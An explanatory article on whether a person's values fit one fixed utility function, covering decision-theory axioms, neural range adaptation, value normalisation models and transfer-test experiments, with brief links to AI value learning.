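# Can a person's values be captured by one fixed utility function?

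## What does it mean to say that a person's values are a utility function?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome a person might face, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Economists base much of their theory of consumers and risk on utility functions, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use them to tell a machine what someone wants. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 87% used utility maximisation in some form, while 79% neither defined nor described "values". The idea that a person's values are a utility function is disputed because people often choose as if they had no single set of numbers for outcomes. In a 1981 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of one group chose a programme described by the 200 people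 it would save, but only 22% of another group chose a numerically identical programme described by the 400 who would die. *Do Humans Want Things?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses that result alongside evidence that neurons encode value relative to a reference point, and questions in what sense humans want states of the world at all.

How much such findings count against the claim that a person's values are a utility function depends on what that claim means. It is more exact than everyday talk of "values" and in some respects weaker.

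### From preferences to numbers

The theory starts with comparisons between two options rather than with numbers. Suppose a person finds B at least as good as A. If she also finds A at least as good as B, she is indifferent between them; otherwise, she strictly prefers B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions that these comparisons must meet before anyone can turn them into a scale. Completeness requires that, for any two options, she finds one at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then she finds C at least as good as A.

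With a finite list of options, these two conditions are enough to give an ordinal utility function. The options can be ranked from worst to best, possibly with ties but with no loops and no pair left unranked, and then given numbers that rise with their rank. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 represents the same ranking as 1, 50, 51.

A ranking of outcomes is not enough for decisions under risk. Take two gambles, each settled by a fair coin. The first yields an outcome numbered 2 or an outcome numbered 4, for an average of 3. The second yields 0 or 5, for an average of 2.5, so the first looks better. But we could relabel the top outcome 10 instead of 5, since the order stays the same, and then the second gamble averages 5 and looks better. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" held that choices reveal only an order, and that economists should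 stop treating utility as a quantity. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* credits Frank Ramsey with solving this problem in 1926, when he saw that choices made under uncertainty reveal more than an order. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944, which became the standard one.

### Finding a person's utilities from gambles

The encyclopedia illustrates their method with a traveller who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. To find how far up the scale Bangkok sits, we first set the two ends arbitrarily, much as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water, giving Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1. We then offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery ticket that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. She might keep Bangkok at p = 0.5 but take the ticket at p = 0.9, so we adjust p until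 she is indifferent. If this happens at p = 0.75, the ticket is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, and Bangkok also gets 0.75 because she finds it exactly as good as the ticket. If she had instead been indifferent at p = 0.1, Bangkok would have scored 0.1, barely above Amsterdam.

The same method works for outcomes beyond the two ends of the scale. If she prefers a fourth city to Cardiff, and is indifferent between Cardiff for certain and an even chance of the fourth city or Amsterdam, then half the fourth city's utility must equal Cardiff's utility of 1, so the fourth city's utility is 2.

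Someone else might have given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5. Bangkok would then get 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Every number on the second scale is four times the number on the first, plus one, and both scales describe the same traveller equally well. On both, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Cardiff's number is five times Amsterdam's only on the second scale, and that ratio doesn't mean Cardiff is five times as good, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10 (in Fahrenheit the two temperatures are 68 and 50). The numbers also can't be used to compare people. Two travellers may give identical answers to every question about lotteries even though one loves Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad of the three cities.

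The method works only if the traveller's answers are consistent, and von Neumann and Morgenstern identified the exact conditions. Her preferences, now over lotteries as well as cities, must be complete and transitive, and they must satisfy two further axioms.

Continuity requires that if a person ranks B between A and C, there are odds at which she finds a gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. So no outcome is so bad that she would refuse every gamble that includes it, however small the risk. Many people reject this when A is death and C is a gain of ten dollars, though the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

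Independence says that if she finds B at least as good as A, the ranking survives when we mix each of them with the same chance of the same third thing. This is the axiom people most famously break. In a puzzle due to the economist Maurice Allais, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 whatever the ticket, and a gamble in which ticket 1 pays nothing, tickets 2–34 pay $2,500 and tickets 35–100 pay $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35–100 now pay nothing under either option. Many people take the safe $2,400 in the first choice and go for the $2,500 in the second. The change affected only tickets on which both options pay alike, so by independence it should have made no difference. In terms of utility, the first choice requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be larger than 0.01 × u($0) + 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires it to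 be smaller. No assignment of numbers to those sums of money can do both. (Whether this convicts the people or the axiom is a separate argument.)

According to the theorem, a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Results of this type are called representation theorems. This one also relies on a small technical assumption that she treats a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall odds.

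### What "single" and "fixed" add

The theorem derives one utility function from one set of preferences, and it does not assume that those preferences stay the same over time or across contexts. A person might satisfy all four axioms on Monday and again on Friday but rank her options differently, which would give her two utility functions in one week. She might also rank the same holidays differently depending on which others the brochure lists. The claim that a person's values are a *single fixed* utility function is therefore much stronger than what von Neumann and Morgenstern proved, because it requires the same function to hold in every context ("single") and at every time ("fixed").

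Because the zero and unit of a utility function can be chosen freely, the traveller's function u in one context and her function v in another count as the same so long as v = a·u + b for some positive number a and some number b. A change of scale alters none of her choices within a context, so it isn't evidence against the claim. A shift in her tipping point would be evidence, for instance if adding a dismal fourth destination to the brochure made her demand a 90% chance of Cardiff before giving up Bangkok. Numbers from different contexts also have to be converted to a common scale before they can be compared. A 0.75 on one scale and a 0.6 on another don't show which outcome she prefers, just as "20 degrees" and "50 degrees" don't show which room is warmer when one thermometer reads Celsius and the other Fahrenheit.

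An example from philosophy shows how context might rule out even an ordinal scale. Suppose speed stands out when a buyer compares cars A and B, safety when she compares B and C, and looks when she compares A and C. She may then find B no worse than A, C no worse than B, but A better than C. She has a sensible reason for each judgment, but together the judgments form a cycle, so no assignment of numbers to the cars can represent them.

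A person with a fixed utility function can still change her choices, because her beliefs can change while her values stay the same. If the traveller drops Bangkok after reading a flood warning, she has changed her mind about what the trip would be like, but her utilities for dry and flooded holidays may be the same as before. If she drops it because she has come to dislike large cities, her utilities have changed, though her bookings could look the same in both cases.

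In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI researchers who aim their systems at "human rewards" take preferences to be static and free of context, which amounts to assuming that a person's utility function is both fixed and single. It is hard to measure how common this assumption is. Smart and colleagues classified 53% of papers as treating values as static, but their readers agreed on that item only 51% of the time, so the figure deserves little weight.

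### Reward, choice and considered value

People who ask whether a person's "values" fit a utility function may mean different things by "values". They may mean reward, which includes both what an outcome delivers, such as juice or money, and the signal the nervous system produces in response. They may mean the pattern of the person's choices, which an observer can record without knowing anything about brains. Or they may mean what the person would endorse on reflection, with time to think and the relevant facts. For example, a man might check his phone every night at midnight and get a small reward from each new message, yet say on reflection that he would gladly be rid of the habit. One could try to fit a utility function to his brain's reward signal, to his nightly behaviour or to his judgement on reflection, but the three functions might not agree, and some might not exist.

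This confusion is easy to fall into because the technical terms have several meanings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that AI researchers use "reward" for the intrinsic desirability of a state, for a biological signal that promotes learning, and sometimes for a goal. "Preference" can likewise mean a disposition to choose something, liking it more, or an all-things-considered judgement in its favour.

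Whether the axioms hold depends on what we mean by preference. Many economists equate preference with choice, which makes completeness hold automatically, because a person who has to choose will choose something. Most philosophers treat preference as a judgement that explains the choice. Completeness then looks doubtful, because it is not obvious that anyone has a settled view on whether it would be better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. A choice may also fail to reflect the judgement behind it. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone picks an apple over a banana because she falsely believes the banana is made of wax, so her choice is no evidence of her taste in fruit. She may also be indifferent and pick at random. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of desire, some philosophers also hold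 that wanting something and judging it good are different states of mind, and that either can move a person to act.

### A summary of preferences, or a quantity in the head?

The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes two views of what a person's utility function is when her choices satisfy the axioms. On the "constructivist" view, the function only summarizes her preferences. On the "realist" view, utility is a psychological quantity that exists independently of any theorem. Jeremy Bentham took this quantity to be pleasure and the absence of pain. Modern realists usually take it to be strength of desire, which allows for a person who strongly desires someone else's happiness even when it makes her less happy.

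The two readings differ on whether a person who breaks the axioms has a utility function. The constructivist says she doesn't, because a utility function is only a summary of preferences that satisfy the axioms. The realist can say that she has one and failed to maximise it.

The theorem shows only that a consistent chooser can be described as maximising expected utility, so it doesn't support realism. Light passing from air into water can be described as taking the quickest route, but nobody concludes that it compares routes. Thoma notes that the theorem is compatible with other descriptions of the same person, and that it takes further argument to show that this one captures her actual desires.

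Neuroscientists have looked for more direct evidence. Petracca (2022) reports in *The utility of goods or actions?* that most neuroeconomists, who study the neural basis of choice, agree that the brain computes some form of utility but have disagreed about whether it attaches to goods (a peach) or to actions (grasping a peach). But Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, dispute that any neurons or brain regions serve the specific purpose of encoding value, even though the activity of many neurons rises and falls with it.

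Whether one fixed function can capture a person's values depends a good deal on what "utility" means. Neurons have been found to code value relative to the alternatives, which is direct evidence about utility if utility is a quantity in the brain, but if it is a summary of preferences, the finding matters only to the extent that it shows up in what people prefer. One reader of *Do Humans Want Things?* made this point in the comments by noting that a person can care whether there is $2 or $2,000,000 in the bank, although no nerve runs from her body to the bank's computers.

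### Reward and value in machines

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains a system by trial and error, separates two of these notions by design. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its task is to maximize the sum of rewards over time. Since an action may bring reward only later, the system also learns a value for each state, which is its estimate of the total reward still to come. After every step it adds the reward it just received to the value of the state it has reached, and moves its old estimate part of the way towards that sum. If the old estimate was 4, the sum is 6 and the system corrects by half the difference, the new estimate is 5. The values change constantly during learning, while the rule that sets the rewards may never change. A change in learned values therefore does not prove a change in goals, in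 a machine or, if brains learn in a similar way, in a person.

In value learning, a machine has to infer what people want from their choices, judgements or words, so that it can act on it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the work into identifying which values bear on a decision and then estimating how a person ranks them. In the best-known technique, inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they had two uses in mind, modelling how humans and animals learn and giving an artificial agent a goal. Developers of chatbots more often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of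 the system's answers, and the developers fit a reward model that predicts those comparisons, then train the system to score well on it.

No one chooses perfectly, so these methods include some randomness. In the most common version, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If the traveller's utility is 1 for Cardiff and 0.75 for Bangkok, she chooses Cardiff 50% of the time when β is 0, about 56% when β is 1, and about 92% when β is 10.

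The formula allows for random mistakes, but it still assumes that one function lies behind all the person's choices and that she is generally good at pursuing it. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call the assumption of near-optimal behaviour a big limitation when the person is still learning how to get what she wants. They prove that an observer can recover such a learner's preferences under some conditions and that no guarantee is possible under others. Their learner has one underlying reward function, but a person may not have one if her valuations depend on the options on offer or on what she happened to receive last week.

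## How does the brain code reward relative to its context?

Neurons signal by firing electrical pulses, called spikes, at rates from zero to a few hundred a second. A neuron's rate fluctuates even when its input stays the same, so small differences in rate are hard to detect. If one neuron had to represent everything from a sip of juice to a house on a single fixed scale, it would fire at almost the same rate for one sip as for two. Recordings from monkeys and brain scans of people suggest that the brain avoids this problem by adjusting the scale to the rewards available. The eye adjusts to light in much the same way, and physiologists understand that process better.

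### The model case: adjusting to light

*Neurons in primary visual cortex represent distribution of luminance* reports that light intensity varies by a factor of at least a billion between day and night. No neuron's firing can cover that range. Within one scene, though, the brightest parts are usually only ten to a hundred times as bright as the darkest, and a visual neuron's responses also span about a hundredfold range, according to *Night skies through animals' eyes*. So the visual system adjusts its sensitivity to the scene, raising it in dim light and lowering it in bright light, where neurons would otherwise stay at their maximum firing rate.

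The eye mostly signals how bright something is compared with its surroundings. Black print in sunlight reflects more light than white paper under a reading lamp, but the print looks black and the paper white in both places. This is very useful for reading, but someone who had only the relative signals from the two scenes could not work out which surface had reflected more light.

Neuroscientists explain such adjustments with efficient coding, the idea that neurons use their limited output to carry as much information as possible about the inputs they are likely to receive. *Network Adaptation Improves Temporal Representation of Naturalistic Stimuli in Drosophila Eye* explains that a message carries the most information when all its symbols occur equally often, so a neuron should use its whole output range in every situation.

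The same reasoning applies to value. Suppose a neuron can fire at up to 50 spikes a second and has to signal values between 0 and 1,000. On a fixed scale, one unit of value changes its rate by 0.05 spikes a second, which would be too small to distinguish from noise. If everything on offer today is worth between 0 and 10, the neuron can use its full range for those values, so one unit changes its rate by 5 spikes a second. A rate of 50 spikes a second then stands for a value of 10 instead of the 1,000 it stood for yesterday.

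### Offer value cells in monkeys

Researchers have looked for this adjustment mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eye sockets. In the usual experiment, a monkey chooses between two juices offered in varying amounts. It prefers juice A when the amounts are equal, but switches to juice B if offered enough of it. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) describes one session in which the monkey treated one drop of A as worth 4.1 drops of B. Researchers can use that exchange rate to put both juices on a single scale of subjective value and check which neurons' activity follows it.

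Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, distinguish three kinds of cell. An offer value cell's firing varies with the value of one juice on offer, such as apple, whichever juice the monkey picks. A chosen value cell's firing varies with the value of the juice the monkey picks, and a taste cell's firing depends on which juice that is.

The apple juice cell fires the same way whether the apple juice is on the left or the right, and whether the alternative is grape juice or water. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai call the second property menu invariance and connect it with transitivity. If the value of apple juice does not depend on what the monkey could have instead, choices based on these values cannot be circular. In this respect, the cells seem consistent with a single utility function.

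In 2009 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa of Washington University in St. Louis reported that neurons that encode value adapt to the range of values available, an effect known as range adaptation. Their firing rises roughly in a straight line with value, and the slope is inversely proportional to the width of the range. Suppose apple juice comes in amounts from 0 to 5 drops and a cell's firing rate rises by 20 spikes a second across that range. Each drop then adds 4 spikes a second. If the experimenter extends the range to 10 drops, each drop adds only 2, so five drops raise the rate by 10 spikes a second instead of 20.

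Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that the cells adapt partially from one trial to the next, but that full adaptation seems to need at least 10 to 20 trials. The "context" for these cells therefore includes a run of recent offers, not just the two juices in front of the monkey.

Offer value cells don't exactly follow the textbook version of efficient coding, in which a sensory neuron carries the most information by devoting most of its firing range to the most common inputs. In one of Rustichini and colleagues' sessions, juice A came in amounts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 drops on 39, 169, 19 and 20 trials. Because 84% of the trials offered one drop or none, a cell that maximised information would be at 84% of its range for one drop, with little range left to distinguish two drops from three. But the average of 447 recorded responses was close to a straight line.

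Rustichini and colleagues therefore judge efficiency by how much the animal can expect to earn. When the slope is steep, noise is less likely to make the monkey take the worse offer by mistake. They proved that, for cells with straight-line responses, adapting the slope to the range maximises the expected payoff, provided that later stages of the circuit correct for the change of scale. (Some correction does seem to happen, since their monkeys' preferences between juices stayed the same when the ranges changed.)

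The adaptation is also incomplete. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded from two monkeys and changed the range of values between the two blocks of trials in each session. The neurons adjusted only partway to both the highest and the lowest value on offer. Their minimum firing was therefore higher in some ranges than in others, and in a simulation this made choices more erratic and lowered the reward obtained. But partial adaptation also favours a stable scale in one respect, because the cell's firing still carries some information about how much juice there is. A fully adapted cell would fire identically for the best offer in a poor block and the best offer in a rich one.

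The link between these cells and choice is less certain. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite a study in which people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex violated transitivity more often than comparable people without it when choosing between foods. This suggests the region matters for consistent choice, but the damage was usually too large to show that offer value cells in particular were responsible. Hayden and Niv doubt that any neurons are dedicated to encoding value.

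### Rescaling in people

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, so most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen across large groups of neurons. In *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation*, participants chose between a fixed payment now and various later payments, whose subjective values covered either a narrow or a wide range. Activity in several brain regions changed with subjective value in a way consistent with range adaptation.

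More recent work connects the rescaling to loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh a possible loss more heavily than an equal gain. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* (Brochard, Daunizeau and Kahnt, 2024) reanalysed two fMRI studies with 54 participants each. Every participant accepted or refused 256 gambles, each with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another, and learned the results only at the end. Possible losses ran from $5 to $20 in both studies, but possible gains ran from $5 to $20 in the first and from $10 to $40 in the second.

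People who saw the larger gains accepted 41% of the gambles with average payoffs that came up in both studies, compared with 54% in the other group. Brochard and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to a dollar won and a dollar lost. In the group with the larger gains, a lost dollar weighed about one and a half times as much as a dollar won, while in the other group the two weighed about the same. With equal weights, a gamble to win $20 or lose $15 is worth 20 − 15 = 5, so a person should accept it. With the heavier weight on losses, it is worth 20 − 1.5 × 15 = −2.5, so she should refuse.

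Brochard and colleagues propose that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex compute a gamble's total value from separate signals for gains and losses, and adapt to the size of those signals. When the gains on offer are large, each dollar of gain counts for less. This changes the balance between gains and losses, so a good gamble can become a bad one. Rescaling only the total value would change the slope of the value signal, but not which gambles are good or bad.

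The evidence for this account is uneven. Both groups showed about the same loss aversion over the first 16 gambles and clearly different levels over the last 16, as expected if the gambles caused the difference. But when tested directly, the difference between the groups did not grow significantly over time (p = 0.43). The larger gains had twice the average as well as twice the spread, so the comparison can't separate adaptation to the range from adaptation to the average. In the scans, activity in one of the five parts of the orbitofrontal cortex examined distinguished between gains less sharply when the range was wide, as predicted. That result (p = 0.032) would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five areas, but the matching result for the gambles' expected value was much stronger (p = 0.0012).

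A person's current goal can change the value signal too. In *The neural computations underlying context dependent attribute-based valuation of complex stimuli*, 95 people online and 35 in a scanner rated 75 items of clothing with three different goals in mind. The goal changed both the ratings and how much each attribute contributed to them, much as warmth might matter a lot on a hike and very little at a party. Visual areas of the brain represented how much of each attribute an item had. Fransen (2026), in *Neural Dynamics of Adaptive Value Computation in the Human Brain*, describes these representations as independent of context. Fransen finds that areas at the front of the brain, including the orbitofrontal cortex, turn them into signals of what each attribute is worth for the current goal. A fixed utility function can allow for this change, because a coat leads to different outcomes on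 a hike and at a party.

Bundles of goods provide a cleaner test of rescaling. Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, asked 14 people how much they would pay for snacks, for other consumer goods and for pairs of these. For each extra dollar someone would pay for an item alone, they would pay only about 73 cents more for a pair containing it. This alone doesn't rule out a fixed utility function, which can give a second snack less value than the first.

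The scans are harder to reconcile with a fixed scale in the brain. Each participant made over 900 choices between a sum of money and either a single item or a pair. In several regions, a program trained to read the value of single items from brain activity could also read the value of pairs, so the brain seems to use a shared code for both. But in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobe, activity tracked how an option compared with others of its kind better than it tracked the option's price in dollars. A $4 snack, which is above average for a single snack, would produce different activity from a $4 pair of snacks, which is below average for a pair.

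Cross and colleagues found that an option's relative standing fitted the activity better than the difference between the option and the money offered against it. That difference might have explained the activity, since they set the sum at the person's median bid for items or for pairs. They also mixed single items and pairs at random, so the rescaling must have happened at once, without the 10 to 20 trials that monkeys' neurons seem to need to adapt fully.

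### Two formulas for relative value

Cross and colleagues could not tell which formula the brain uses to rescale value, because the two leading candidates both imply a weaker response to value for pairs. Bavard, Palminteri and Kahnt (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, set the two out for someone who learns from rewards. Range normalisation scores a reward R by its position between the lowest and highest rewards in its context:

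(R − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin)

Divisive normalisation scores it by its share of the total:

R / (sum of all the rewards in the context)

The divisive rule comes from vision research, where it describes how a neuron's response shrinks as the neurons around it become more active. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* treats it as a standard computation across the senses and in decision-making. Bavard and colleagues call it the dominant view of how the brain rescales value.

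A person might learn about three options worth 14, 50 and 86 points in one context, and two options worth 14 and 32 points in another. Under range normalisation, the 50-point option scores (50 − 14) / (86 − 14) = 36 / 72 = 0.5. The 32-point option scores (32 − 14) / (32 − 14) = 1, because it is the best in its context. If she updates her estimates from these scores, as described earlier for reinforcement learning, they settle near 0.5 for the 50-point option and near 1 for the 32-point option, so she learns to value the smaller reward more highly.

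Within one context, either rule only changes the scale, so she still ranks 86 above 50 above 14. Her ranking can go wrong when she compares a score from one context with a score from the other without converting them back to points.

Partial adaptation would reduce such errors but might not eliminate them. Suppose the stored value is the average of the range score and the actual reward, with 100 points counting as 1. The 86-point option then scores 0.93 and the 32-point option 0.66, so they are ranked correctly, whereas under full range normalisation they tie at 1. But the 50-point option scores 0.5, which is still below the 32-point option.

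The divisive rule distorts the same rewards differently. In the first context, the rewards of 14, 50 and 86 points add up to 150, so they score about 0.09, 0.33 and 0.57. In the second, the rewards of 14 and 32 points add up to 46, so they score about 0.30 and 0.70. The 32-point option therefore scores higher than the 86-point one, and 14 points score over three times as high in the second context as in the first. Some versions of the rule add a constant to the sum, which reduces this distortion. With a constant of 50, the 86-point option scores 0.43 and the 32-point option 0.33, but the 50-point option scores 0.25, still below the 32-point one.

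The clearest disagreement between the rules appears when a context gains an option. Bavard and colleagues used four contexts, in which the average rewards give these scores:

| Rewards in the context | Range normalisation | Divisive normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 14, 50 | 0, 1 | 0.22, 0.78 |
| 14, 32, 50 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.15, 0.33, 0.52 |
| 14, 86 | 0, 1 | 0.14, 0.86 |
| 14, 50, 86 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.09, 0.33, 0.57 |

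Adding a 32-point option to the first context doesn't change the range scores of 14 and 50, because the lowest and highest rewards stay the same. The divisive score of 50 drops from 0.78 to 0.52 because the total is larger. The divisive score of 86 also drops when a 50-point option is added to its context. An option outside the old range changes the scores under both rules. If 86 is added to 14 and 50, the score of 50 falls from 1 to 0.5 under range normalisation and from 0.78 to 0.33 under divisive normalisation.

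The monkey recordings seem to fit the range rule better than the divisive rule. Offer value cells follow the value of one juice and adapt to that juice's own range, whereas a cell that divided the value of apple juice by the total on offer would fire less whenever the alternative improved. Bavard and colleagues had people learn these four sets of options and then choose between options from different sets, and the choices counted against the divisive rule.

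## Does relative coding change what people choose?

Rescaling in the brain need not affect choices, as the monkeys' stable preferences between juices showed. Under either formula for relative value, it can mislead a person only when she compares options she learned about in separate contexts. In transfer tests, which set up such comparisons, people sometimes prefer the option that paid them less. This result has several possible explanations, some of which are compatible with a fixed utility function.

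### How a transfer test works

The participant sees two abstract symbols. Each pays out with a fixed probability, which she isn't told. Over many trials, she picks one, sees what it paid, and learns which is better. In "full feedback" versions, she also sees what the other symbol would have paid. Trials with a second pair of symbols are mixed in. Each pair is a context, and symbols from different pairs never appear together at this stage.

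After 30 to 45 trials with each pair, the experimenter begins the transfer test by asking her to choose between symbols from different pairs. The experimenter usually hides the results, so she has to rely on what she learned before. She should do well on every new pairing if she learned how much reward each symbol gives. But if she learned only how each symbol compared with its old partner, she will overrate symbols that had poor partners.

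In one experiment in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham, 2017), 24 people learned two pairs of symbols. The symbols in one pair paid out 70% and 50% of the time, and those in the other paid out 70% and 20% of the time. The two 70% symbols are worth the same, so someone who has learned the odds has no reason to prefer either. Klein and colleagues found that when the symbols were put into new pairs, people's choices did not match the values a standard learning algorithm would have reached.

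Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) repeated this design, with small variations, in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*. With full feedback, 73% of 94 people chose the good symbol that had been paired with a much worse one. With feedback only on the chosen symbol, 63% of 49 people did, which could be chance (p = 0.08).

### Choosing a loss over a gain

A preference between two equally good symbols costs nothing. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, found preferences that would cost people money. Their 60 participants learned four pairs:

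| Pair | Better symbol | Worse symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Win €1 or nothing | 75% chance of winning | 25% chance of winning |
| Win 10 cents or nothing | 75% chance of winning | 25% chance of winning |
| Lose 10 cents or nothing | 25% chance of losing | 75% chance of losing |
| Lose €1 or nothing | 25% chance of losing | 75% chance of losing |

In the transfer test, people chose the better 10-cent symbol in 71% of the pairings that included it and the worse €1 symbol in 41% of its pairings, even though the 10-cent symbol pays 7.5 cents on average and the €1 symbol pays 25 cents. People also chose the 10-cent symbol more often when the two were paired with each other.

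This result alone doesn't rule out a fixed utility function. If winning €1 is worth less than three times as much to someone as winning 10 cents, then 0.75 × u(10 cents) is larger than 0.25 × u(€1), and she should prefer the 10-cent symbol. Her preferences would be consistent, although it would be strange to value such small amounts this way.

Another reversal is harder to explain this way. People chose the better symbol from the 10-cent loss pair more often than the worse symbol from the 10-cent win pair. Each symbol does nothing three-quarters of the time. Otherwise, the loss symbol takes away 10 cents and the win symbol gives 10 cents. If a person knows what each symbol does, no utility function that rises with money can rank the loss symbol higher. Bavard and colleagues fitted a model in which each person had a fixed utility function that flattened as sums grew. It predicted choices during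 learning about as well as their best model did, but it could not produce this reversal in the transfer test.

Their best model scored each outcome as w times its relative value plus (1 − w) times its actual value, and the average w was about 0.5. A model that used only actual values predicted choices better than one that used only relative values in the first 40 trials of a session, but worse in the last 40. The weight w was also larger in the experiment that gave full feedback on half the trials (0.58) than in the one that never gave it (0.34). People with a larger w were better at learning the low-stakes 10-cent pairs but did worse in the transfer test.

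So people kept some information about amounts, and their choices in the transfer test were better than chance overall. But this information may not be absolute. The model in *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* (2026) produces a similar mixture from two relative scores, one for an outcome's position among all the outcomes in the experiment and one for its position among those on the current trial. Someone who codes €1 as "high for this experiment" can compare it with 10 cents, but might not be able to compare it with a reward from outside the experiment.

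### Range normalisation against divisive normalisation

The 2018 experiments offered only pairs of options, so they were poorly suited to distinguishing the two formulas for relative value. In their 2023 study, Bavard and colleagues tested 500 people in eight experiments, most of which mixed contexts of two and three options. In the first experiment, participants saw each of the four contexts from the previous section 45 times, with full feedback. They then took a transfer test that showed each of the 45 possible pairs of the ten symbols four times.

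People chose the 86-point symbol from the three-option context slightly more often than the one from the two-option context, although under the divisive rule a third symbol should lower its value. The main evidence for the range rule came from the 50-point symbols. People chose a 50-point symbol less often if it had been the middle option, between 14 and 86, than if it had been the best in its context.

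The range rule also failed to account for three results. It gives the best symbol in every context a score of 1, but people preferred best symbols worth 86 points to best symbols worth 50, which again suggests that they remembered something about amounts. It doesn't explain why the best symbol gained from having two rivals instead of one. And it puts the middle symbol in the three-symbol contexts exactly halfway between the lowest and the highest, but people chose it almost as rarely as the lowest.

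Bavard and colleagues fixed the last fault by raising the range score to a power estimated for each person. The average power was about 3, which turns a middle score of 0.5 into 0.5³ = 0.125. This improved the fit but doesn't explain the pattern.

Even the better formula predicted choices only modestly well. Bavard and colleagues fitted each model to the learning phase and used it to predict the 180 transfer choices. The average log-likelihood (higher is better) was −117 for the range rule, −143 for the divisive rule and −275 for absolute values. Giving each option a 50% chance on every choice would score about −125. The range rule therefore did slightly better than chance and the divisive rule did worse, although the version with the added power reached −98. Confident wrong predictions lower this score sharply, which partly explains the very low figure for absolute values.

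A further experiment suggests why people undervalued the middle symbols. People had chosen these only about 7% of the time during learning, so Bavard and colleagues made the best symbol unavailable on many trials, leaving a choice between the middle one and the worst. In the transfer test, people then valued the middle symbol much more highly, at roughly the value the plain range rule predicts. Its payoff and the range of its context had not changed, so the difference must have come from how often people had chosen it or how often it had been the best choice available. These two explanations have since become rival theories.

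### The same gambles described in words and numbers

Most of this research used participants from a few rich Western countries. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, tested 561 people in 11 countries, including Argentina, India, Iran, Japan and Morocco. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Participants learned about pairs of symbols. In some pairs, each symbol gave either 10 points or nothing, and in others, either 1 point or nothing. One symbol in each pair gave points 75% of the time and the other 25%.

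The most revealing pairing in the transfer test set a 25% chance of 10 points against a 75% chance of 1 point. The 10-point option was worth more on average (2.5 points against 0.75), but its symbol had been the worse one in its original pair, while the 1-point symbol had been the better one in its pair. People chose the option with the higher average payoff only 33% of the time. The rate was below half in every country and did not differ significantly between countries, though with about 51 people per country, the study could easily have missed small differences. Participants were mostly young adults, so the samples varied more in nationality than in age.

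When the same people then faced the same choice with the chances and points written out, they chose the higher payoff about 60% of the time. Dislike of risk may explain the other 40% of choices, and risk attitudes in the written task did vary between countries. But it can't explain why the same person would turn down a gamble she had learned about and accept it on paper.

In another pairing, people chose between a 75% chance of 10 points and a 75% chance of 1 point. They chose the 10 points only 56% of the time when they had learned the options from experience, but about 90% of the time when they read the numbers. Presumably very few of them valued 1 point as much as 10. They seem to have remembered that each symbol was the better one in its original pair, but only partly remembered how many points it gave.

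A person with a fixed utility function can still make different choices when her beliefs change. If she thinks a symbol pays more than it does, she can choose it while valuing money in the ordinary way. Experiments by Bavard and colleagues in 2023 provide direct evidence of such errors. People rated each symbol's average payoff from 0 to 100, and their ratings for symbols worth 50 depended on whether the symbol had been the best or the middle option in its context. Choices simulated from these ratings matched people's real choices almost perfectly. At least part of the distortion from relative coding was therefore in people's estimates of how many points a symbol paid, rather than in how much they cared about points.

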